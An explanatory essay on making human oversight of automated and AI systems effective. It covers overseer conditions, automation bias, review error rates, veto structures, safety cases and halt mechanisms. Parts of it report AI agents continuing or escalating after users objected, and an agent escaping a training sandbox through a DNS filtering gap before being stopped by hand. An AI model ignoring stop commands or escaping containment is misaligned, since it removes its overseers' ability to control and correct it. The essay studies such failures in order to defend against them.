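Nobody could have stopped the PocketOS deletion by hand, but many automated decisions leave a person time to intervene. Whether that person acts well depends as much on the job they have been given as on the controls they have. They have to be alert, informed and willing to act when the system goes wrong, which may not have happened for months.

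According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), overseers are effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control and intentions that fit the role. The paper's reasoning is that people can reliably avert a risk only if some action would avert it, they know about both the risk and the action, they can carry the action out, and they want to.

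### The four conditions as design choices

Causal power is the ability to change what the system does or the effects of what it does. Sterz and colleagues do not count "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work, as causal power. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that assesses university applicants, it may be enough for staff to be able to disregard its recommendation.

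Telling an AI agent to stop may have no effect. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents, found that the most common reason intervention failed with less autonomous agents was that the agent continued or escalated after receiving the user's objection (25 of 42 cases). With more autonomous agents, users could intervene only late or not at all in 54 of 60 cases. Because the study covers only failures, it cannot show how often stopping works. It does give designers a good reason to make the stop command end the agent's process or revoke its credentials, so that stopping doesn't depend on how the agent interprets a message.

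Stopping a system must also leave things in a safe state, which someone has to choose beforehand. A robot arm can often freeze where it is, but a car should pull over rather than halt in the fast lane. A coding agent can work on a copy of the code, which developers can discard if they stop the agent. For the hospital's scan tool, the safe state is having enough radiologists on the rota to read the scans without it.

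Overseers have epistemic access when they understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would cause. Much of this depends on what the system displays. An approval screen, for example, should show the command, its likely effect and whether it is reversible. Sterz and colleagues also suggest logs, what-if analyses and controls that let the overseer slow the system down. Overseers need expertise in the task as well, because a good display is of little use to someone who doesn't know the work. Their training should include faulty outputs so that they learn to recognise failure.

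Self-control means that overseers can decide on an action and carry it out, which requires them to stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Hiring a more conscientious person may help a little, but the designer can gain more by changing the workload, shift length and task variety. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the four conditions to features of a good job, including autonomy, stimulating tasks, mastery and a sense that the work matters.

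Fitting intentions are the hardest of the four conditions to design for. A racist who oversees university admissions could meet the other three and use them to do harm. Conflicting roles are a more ordinary problem. A personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software's ranking may find that correcting it means inviting people who look weaker on paper. Reporting rules can also distort intentions. If people must justify an override but not an acceptance, some will let a doubtful output stand. An employer could reduce this imbalance by also asking people to justify a sample of acceptances.

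### Why supervision decays

An overseer can meet all four conditions when a system goes live and fail them a year later. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises her argument that the more a system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on. This leaves them least prepared for the cases that still need a person, which are the rare and difficult ones.

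People are bad at staying vigilant for long periods when little happens, and a reliable system makes this worse. Someone who has checked hundreds of outputs and found no faults has a good reason to focus on other things, and if nothing bad follows, they check even less the next time. Sterz and colleagues cite the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey, who call this "learned carelessness".

Automation bias affects people even while they are looking at the case. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides it into errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them.

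*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of the effect from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, thechance of a correct rating fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers invented the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong, so the figures in a clinic would probably be different. A better product would make fewer errors, but its users might trust it more and miss a larger share of them.

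Wrong advice can lead people to make worse decisions than they would with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made accurate decisions much more likely, but incorrect recommendations made participants less accurate than they were without AI.

AI agents also create approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues report that when an agent keeps asking for permission, users stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both regard this as a core vulnerability, and Google DeepMind expects attackers to induce it. Asking for approval more often can therefore make a system less safe. In an example from *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a reviewer who has reached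 the three-hundredth routine request approves a malicious action, while one who gets only five requests reads each carefully.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, which is a hypothesis rather than an observed effect. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next user will then find it even easier to approve without thinking.

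Experience seems to change how people supervise agents. The Singapore Consensus cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. They may have stopped reading every request and started watching for signs of trouble, which could be a sensible use of limited attention. The measurements don't show whether users interrupt at the right moments.

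### Taking over, catching errors and working together

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three jobs an overseer may have: taking over when the machine fails, catching its errors, and achieving a better result with it than either could alone. Evidence about one job is a poor guide to the others. For example, a radiologist who reads scans very well unaided may still overlook an automated tool's mistakes.

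Taking over requires skills that the person may no longer practise. Colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen, offers a rare chance to measure this. A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues looked at examinations that experienced doctors performed without the software. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the software came into use.

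Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss of skill in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after use of AI software, and measured how often an examination found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of examinations before using the software and 27.2% afterwards. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software. When they then worked without it, their rate was 36.3%, not significantly different from their starting rate.

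The studies may disagree because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. Their trial could have missed a modest effect, since some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase (one did only 14). Mitchell and colleagues' claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" is too strong as a general rule, but the Polish result is worrying enough that a hospital should measure unaided performance rather than assume it. Neither study covers a sudden handover, in which a driver or pilot has seconds to grasp a situation they were not following.

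The most direct evidence on how well people catch AI agents' errors comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 36 people with at least basic knowledge of the programming language Python each worked on six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that the automatic checks caught, and in two it had a defect that they missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

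Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, but frequent users of AI agents did no better than others. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

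A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small and come from different tasks, but the difference remained after a statistical correction for task difficulty.

Silent defects also reach real users. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes how an agent made by Lovable, a company whose product builds software from written requests, wrote a login check that worked backwards, blocking permitted users and admitting everyone else. Nothing in the build process caught the flaw. More than 170 applications went out with it, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

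People may do better if they check what they are best placed to judge. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) covers three experiments that a person ran with a team of AI agents. The person detected only 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that one group of agents made, but a low detection rate is not disastrous if other people or systems catch the remaining errors. The agents often found faults through code and logs, while the person judged whether the results made physical sense, frequently by looking at plots.

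The third job, doing better together, has by far the largest literature. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, measuring results in Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (−0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

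In one set of experiments in that analysis, people sorting pictures of birds were 81% accurate alone, the AI was 73% accurate, and the two together were 90% accurate. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the machine at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule it.

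Generative AI has not changed the overall picture. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to gather 1,955 effect sizes from 420 newer papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35), although only 171 of the effect sizes allowed the second comparison. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that tested 50 physicians on diagnostic reasoning. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

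Overseers may still be useful despite these findings. In nearly all the experiments in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving advice, which is different from supervising an agent that acts. The experiments also measured average performance, and an overseer meant to prevent a rare disaster could lower the average a little and still be worth having. But an organisation that justifies having reviewers by saying they improve accuracy should check that they do.

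### When review adds errors

Reviewers can make results worse by overturning outputs that were correct. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs and 100 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 70 of the errors and misses 30, but also overturns 2% of the 9,900 correct outputs, which adds 198 new errors. The total rises from 100 errors to 228.

Review reduces the total only if the reviewer overturns fewer than 70 correct outputs, and 70 out of 9,900 is about 0.7%. In general, if e is the system's error rate, c the share of errors that the reviewer catches and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overturns, review helps when

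f < c × e / (1 − e)

As the system improves, a reviewer can overturn fewer correct outputs before adding more errors than they fix. If only 10 outputs in 10,000 are wrong, a reviewer who still catches 70% of them reaches that point after overturning about 0.07% of the correct ones. A reviewer who helped with last year's model may therefore do harm with this year's, even if they are just as good at the job.

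One solution is to have a second reviewer check the overrides. The first reviewer in the example made 268, of which 70 were right and 198 wrong. Suppose the second reviewer does not know which answer came from the machine, upholds 90% of the justified overrides and rejects 80% of the mistaken ones. That leaves 63 corrections and about 40 new errors, so the total number of errors falls to 77. The second reviewer has to reject at least 68% of the mistaken overrides for this arrangement to beat having no review.

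Another solution is to show the reviewer fewer correct outputs. Suppose an automatic monitor picks out 500 outputs that include 60 of the 100 errors. A single reviewer with the same abilities as before would catch 42 of those 60 errors and wrongly overturn about 9 of the 440 correct outputs.

| Arrangement | Machine errors left | Correct outputs overturned | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0 | 100 |
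| One reviewer sees all 10,000 outputs | 30 | 198 | 228 |
| A second reviewer checks the 268 overrides | 37 | 40 | 77 |
| One reviewer sees 500 selected outputs | 58 | 9 | 67 |

The totals treat all errors as equally harmful, which they seldom are. The single reviewer who sees everything is still worth having if a machine error does more than about 2.8 times as much harm as a mistaken override (198 divided by 70). A missed haemorrhage probably exceeds that ratio easily, because a mistaken override often leads only to an unnecessary second look. Nobody can tell whether a reviewer makes the system safer without estimating how often each kind of error occurs and how much harm it does.

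### Air defence crews

Air defence systems identify and track aircraft and missiles and can shoot them down. Their crews are a good example of people who still have the controls but lose the judgement they need to use them. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 of these systems and studied failures in which four of them brought down civilian or friendly aircraft. As designers gave the machines more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, a role Bode and Watts call "minimal but impossibly complex".

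According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the manufacturer of the US Army's Patriot system has described it as automated with a human override. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches in all, so nearly one in five hit an allied aircraft. The American defence think tank CNAS (2017) attributes the two incidents to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

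The general then in charge of the Army's air defence branch was concerned about the crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. Breaking Defense quotes John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, as calling an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

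In terms of the four conditions, the crews had causal power, since they could override the system. But they often lacked the knowledge of when the computer was likely to be wrong, and the attention to notice when it was. Bode and Watts therefore list three prerequisites for meaningful control of a targeting decision, in addition to the ability to abort. Operators must understand how the system works, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice of target rather than simply trust it.

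Bode and Watts want international law to require all three. But an incoming missile may leave no time for scrutiny, and these systems exist largely to stop such missiles. A commander could allow automatic fire only against missiles and require a person's judgement for aircraft. That works only if the system can tell them apart, and Bode and Watts list track classification among the known weaknesses.

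Better training would help, but Bode and Watts warn that it is not a complete solution. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. Operators can help improve the interface if designers consult them early enough. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that military accidents are more likely when developers hear from operators only in final testing, when it is too late to change the basic design.

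### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, people can usually find something that the last person at the controls should have done differently. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator of an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Elish's examples include the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. The same pattern recurred after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, when prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

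The four conditions help to distinguish fair blame from unfair blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three (causal power, epistemic access and self-control) together make an overseer morally responsible for dealing with a risk. If a display hid the danger, or the warning came half a second before the crash, the operator was not morally responsible for preventing the crash, even if the job description included that duty.

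In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had a choice. Overseers who feel that nothing depends on them may well also try less hard, in which case a token role would weaken the safeguard as well as being unfair.

An operator is still to blame if they were rested and had clear information and plenty of time but didn't look, or if they took a shift knowing they were unfit for it. Elish's point is about people whose control was nominal. It is best to identify them before an accident, which an organisation can do by writing down what the operator will be able to see, how long they will have and what they can do about it. If that isn't enough to prevent a particular harm, the document should name somebody else who will answer for that harm.

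### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies, some for companies that build agents and some for organisations that use them. The evidence for most of these remedies comes from psychology or other industries rather than from trials with people who supervise agents.

One of the better-supported ideas is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This reduces how much the machine's answer anchors theirs. But it takes time, and Sterz and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues note that users tend to like such systems less, so it suits a few important decisions better than hundreds of routine ones.

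Explaining the machine's output is a more popular remedy, but the evidence for it is weaker. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 one, people working with AI outperformed people alone by a wider margin when the AI's output came with an explanation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the 74 papers behind the 2024 results, found that explanations were associated with better combined performance when participants also learned whether their decisions had been right, and with worse performance when they didn't. Such feedback may be what makes explanations useful, but the studies compared differ in other ways too, so this isn't proven.

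Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment also suggests that feedback helps. Participants saw their results after the first round, and their success rate with silent defects rose from 28% to 51% in the second. The experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so practice could account for some of the gain. Still, feedback takes little effort to provide, and many reviewers never learn what happened to the cases they approved.

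Dividing the work between people and AI may be more effective than having a person redo what the system has done. In the 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they regard the finding as exploratory. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system uses it. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. For certain tasks, this has been more accurate than letting the person choose freely.

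To preserve skills, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the work without AI. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that this may not be enough, because the doctors were still performing unaided examinations when their detection rate fell. It is not known how much unaided practice is needed. Mitchell and colleagues' recommendations for fatigue include enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and sharing long watches among several people.

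Organisations can also monitor the reviewers, for instance by planting known errors or checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job. Monitoring with a poor measure can be worse than not monitoring at all. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Software that treated constant activity as diligence would have given lower ratings to the people who paused to think and fixed the defect.

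Reviewers can adopt few of these remedies alone. They can make a habit of forming their own view first, but whoever controls the budget and the schedule has to provide a second checker, a shorter shift or a slower agent.

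## Giving managers, safety staff and boards the power to stop the system

A reviewer can reject an output but usually lacks the authority to reduce the system's permissions or stop it running. The organisation decides whether to deploy the system, what it may access, how quickly to expand its use, and when to halt it.

OpenAI made decisions of all four kinds in 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company moves a model through three stages: research in a sealed environment, use by its own staff, and release. Before each move, reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards. At the second stage the model gains access to the internet and to the company's internal messages, source code and parts of its infrastructure, so the reviewers are also deciding whether to grant that access.

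In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.) The company also estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, an expense no individual reviewer could have authorised.

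### Owners, vetoes and defaults

An organisation can give a decision to one owner or let several people veto it. A single owner can decide quickly, and everyone knows whom to ask afterwards. Giving several people a veto stops more bad decisions, but also more good ones.

Suppose three leaders review proposed training runs. Each recognises half of dangerous runs and objects to 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent.

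| Rule | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One leader decides | 50% | 10% |
| Two of three must object | 50% | 2.8% |
| Any one can veto | 87.5% | 27.1% |

If one run in a hundred is dangerous, giving all three leaders a veto blocks about 45 more safe runs for each extra dangerous run it stops, compared with letting one of them decide. That trade-off is poor for an ordinary software update but may be worthwhile for a run that could let a model attack other companies' systems, particularly since a blocked team can usually fix the problem and apply again.

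The benefit of giving managers, safety staff and boards separate vetoes depends on them making different mistakes. If all three read the same memo and miss the same flaw, three vetoes give little more protection than one. Vetoes also give less protection if the chief executive can replace anyone who uses one.

Safety staff can work inside the team that builds the product or outside it. Those inside the team hear about problems early and can still change the design, but the manager who sets their targets also has a launch date to meet. Those outside it are freer to object but depend on the builders for information. Either arrangement can weaken as people leave. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that, of the technical and security leaders originally on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, only the head of security and the chief scientist remained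 in the same or similar roles.

The organisation must also decide what happens when nobody responds. By default, a training run or product release should not go ahead without approval, because waiting mainly costs money. A system that is already running should be paused unless someone can justify continuing. Under the monitoring procedure OpenAI described in August, a highest-priority alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

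Stopping is a bad default where people depend on the system from minute to minute, unless someone is ready to take over its work.

### Safety cases as a decision procedure

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed borrowing the method from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument that its makers can defend for a given context. A safety case for a model in a sealed test environment does not cover the same model once it can read staff messages.

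In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", since new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability and makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the procedure in the guidelines:

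1. The team that wants the run writes the safety case. It covers alignment training (which should make the model less likely to misbehave), containment and live monitoring.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
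4. The company's oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
5. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, a prepared plan pauses every run that relied on it.

For example, a team might claim that a run will not affect any computer outside the research environment. It could argue that the model is unlikely to try, that the sandbox will contain it if it does, and that monitors will catch and stop it if the sandbox fails. The claim about the sandbox might rest on the assumption that no traffic can leave through any network service. Each assumption needs evidence, such as results from testers who spent two weeks trying to break out of the sandbox.

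Writing the argument down helps managers decide what to do, because everyone can see which discoveries would invalidate it. If a colleague finds that the system could get out through the network, the second part of the argument fails, and so does the case for every other run in the same environment. Without a written list of the argument's assumptions, managers would have to work out during an emergency which runs to stop.

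The dissent report addresses a weakness in the three vetoes: senior leaders have little time, and if they read only the training team's account, they will tend to share its blind spots. A second account makes their mistakes more independent, provided its author has enough time and access to check the substance of the team's account. It also helps if the dissenter's promotion doesn't depend on the team whose run is under review.

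The guidelines also make the senior leaders in charge of a run responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and count both in their performance reviews. This gives the people with the most influence over a run a personal reason to care about its safety. But if a reviewer only counts incidents, a leader can improve their score by classing incidents as minor.

### An alert that someone answered

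On 20 September, eight days before OpenAI published the guidelines, one of its agents escaped containment during a training task that involved searching for information. The agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

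One of the September guidelines would not have closed this gap. As IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) describes it, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, but on 20 September somebody acknowledged the alert in three minutes. The August procedure is stronger here, because its 30-minute countdown stops only when the teams have shown that the alert is false. If that procedure applied to this alert, staff should have paused the run about two hours before they did.

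A designer who copies the automatic pause should therefore make its timer stop only when the alert is resolved. A separate, shorter timer can page someone else if the alert goes unacknowledged.

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated, and added barriers at two independent layers. It had also been building a faster way to stop its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job running a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

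凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) explains the mechanism. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model being trained. Depending on the risk, they raise an alert or pause the job directly by sending its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. The system temporarily stores earlier permissions, which causes the delay of up to 35 seconds that OpenAI is working to remove. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, every request that depends on it fails until the service returns.

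The halt happens in the shared software that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. It also does not depend on the model's cooperation, which makes it considerably better than a stop command that an agent may ignore.

But the 35 seconds cover only the time to act, which is the last part of the time condition. On 20 September, up to 18 minutes passed before anyone acknowledged the alert. If that person had decided at once and Control Room had worked, the agent would have stopped after about 19 minutes instead of 168. Shortening the 35 seconds would have made little difference.

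Even so, a large group of agents can do a lot in 35 seconds. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem, according to 日本時事新聞. If each took one action every 10 seconds, they would take 35,000 actions before the halt. A program that the model started earlier may also keep running after the model's output stops, so the sandbox still has to contain it. A halt also does not remove what the model has already contributed to other work. IT之家 reports that OpenAI wants its teams to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading answers.

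### What is in force and who can restart

OpenAI published these measures over about three months, and some were more established than others. At the end of September it was still introducing the guidelines and expected to revise them. By November it described the halt system and the stage reviews as already in use.

| Measure | Standing in autumn 2026 | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Central halt of model output | In force for all frontier research jobs, with an extension to other research under way | A monitor's signal or a decision to intervene |
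| Automatic stop when a model reaches the internet during research | In force | A monitor |
| Safety review before staff use and before release | In force | A proposal to move the model to the next stage |
| Safety case and dissent report before a frontier reinforcement learning run | Guideline, with the framework unfinished | A plan to start or continue the run |
| Veto for each senior reviewer | Guideline, with introduction under way | An objection by any one of them |
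| Automatic pause after an unacknowledged alert | Guideline, with introduction under way | A timer |
| Safety in the performance reviews of leaders | Guideline, with introduction under way | The regular review |

The difference matters most for training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet duties under California and European Union law, applies its risk assessments to models the company has released and, in some cases, to those it uses internally. A model that escapes during its first training run has not yet been released or used internally. OpenAI's own rules, which it can change, largely determine whether anyone may veto that run.

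The conditions for restarting a halted run are clearer than who decides whether they have been met. TechSpot reported that, after the September escape, OpenAI would resume work once it had validated its fixes and completed more adversarial testing. It would not resume the model that escaped, and planned a new run with better alignment training. In August, the company had examined its paused jobs one by one, and many stayed paused until they could move to a more secure environment.

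The general rules are the closest thing to a policy on who can approve restarting a halted run. The September guidelines require documentation before a team starts or continues a run. If "continuing" includes restarting, each senior reviewer can block a restart. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. On that reading, the leadership makes the final decision on a restart, though it is also under the most pressure to resume. It would be better to name who approves a restart after each kind of halt, and to choose someone other than the leader whose run is waiting.

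In Control Room, research jobs stop when the service fails, even though nobody has judged them dangerous, and they can request output again as soon as engineers repair the service. That is reasonable after a power cut, but if somebody has tampered with the system, repairing it should not also count as permission to resume.

### The cord and the launch poll

Factories and space agencies gave people well below board level the power to stop work long before AI laboratories existed. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull the andon cord to stop production, and Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that nobody may punish them for it. In practice, pulling the cord first summons a team leader. If the two of them solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation, the line keeps moving; otherwise, it stops automatically.

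The cord works because it makes speaking up easy. A worker doesn't need proof of a defect or permission from a manager, and most false alarms take a minute of the team leader's time. The line also stops by default if nobody clears the problem. OpenAI's August alert procedure works similarly, with paged teams in place of the team leader and a 30-minute limit in place of the length of a workstation.

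A launch poll deals with a rarer and larger decision. Before a rocket lifts off, launch controllers ask each station whether it is ready, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that nobody has to persuade the others, so an engineer who is unsure about a fuel valve can hold the launch even if a hundred colleagues want to proceed.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows the limits of a launch readiness poll. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's boosters warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working. Their managers first supported their advice against launching, then reversed it under pressure from NASA staff. The presidential commission on the accident found that the people who made the final decision to launch did not know of the original advice. The stations in the poll reported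 that they were ready, the shuttle launched, and all seven people aboard died.

*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* notes that the Challenger engineers could advise but had no veto. It proposes that four separate groups at OpenAI should have to approve a risky deployment, and that each should have a button to halt work in an emergency. It adds that such a scheme "works if you mean it, easy to ignore if you don't". Challenger also suggests a narrower rule, which is to give a veto to whoever understands the component most likely to fail, even if that person is junior or works for a supplier.

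AI laboratories can copy the cord more easily than the poll. Pausing a training run loses computing time, but the pause can end within the hour, so many people can safely hold the right to order one. At OpenAI, any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group decides when colleagues disagree. That right is separate from the right to stop a run. An employee who notices something odd at three in the morning needs a way to stop the run immediately, while disclosure can wait.

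A cord that anyone can pull is less suitable where stopping the system is dangerous. Any nurse should be able to report a fault in the hospital's scan tool, and perhaps to suspend its use for one patient. But if one nurse could switch it off for the whole hospital, doing so by mistake could leave the night shift with more scans than it can read. Instead, staff who suspect even a single fault should call in the clinical lead, who has the authority to suspend the tool and knows who is on duty.

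### Named decision records

The power to stop a system only helps if people use it, and a lone objector has good reason to stay silent. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that organisations open a record for every consequential decision before acting on it. The record would name the person who made the decision, the people who provided evidence for it and anyone who objected in advance, along with their objections. It would also state whether the decision was still reversible, and later add how it turned out.

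The public summary of the record identifies the person who owned the decision and reports whether anyone challenged it. The challenger's name stays in the full version, which only an independent supervisor reads, so a junior engineer can object without becoming known as the person who delayed the product. The record also names anyone who overrode a warning, so a senior manager cannot overrule an objection anonymously. The challenger's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going ahead.

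Suppose a company wants to let its coding agent delete live data without asking. The security engineer objects because the last backup is a week old. The managing director approves the change anyway, writing that customers could re-enter a week of bookings. If the data later disappears, nobody can claim the loss was unforeseeable. More usefully, having to write down the reason may persuade the director to pay for daily backups first.

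Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers of a serious failure to judge the decision rather than its outcome. They would check whether the person who made the decision disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the warning in writing. If reviewers judged the outcome instead, managers would learn to avoid any decision that might go wrong, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. The same principle would improve OpenAI's plan to count safety in performance reviews. A leader who reported an incident promptly and had answered the dissent report properly should score better than one who avoided incidents by luck.

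The record's value depends largely on which decisions it covers. A release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, and an earlier one, such as which test to skip, may have made the release hard to refuse. But if every decision needs a record, people will fill in the forms without thinking, as they do when approving an agent's requests for the three-hundredth time. Rosenbacke and colleagues don't specify which decisions are important enough to record. A workable rule might be to record any decision that widens a system's permissions, removes a safeguard or classes an incident as minor.

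An organisation also has to know which agents it is running. An agent may keep following its instructions after the person who set it up has left. In a 2026 survey that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite, 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents in use, and only a fifth had a procedure for retiring old agents. (A vendor of control tools paid for the survey, so the figures are rough.) Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register that gives every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions this purpose requires, and an expiry date. The agent stops on that date unless the owner renews it, whereas software usually runs until somebody switches it off.

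Anonymity for dissenters is the weakest part of the proposal. In a team of six, everyone will know who complained about the backups. Keeping the name out of a document helps protect a dissenter from distant executives and future employers, but a dissenter also needs protection from their line manager, which requires a rule against retaliation and someone outside the team to enforce it.

### The OpenAI board in November 2023

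On 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Five days later he was set to return, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

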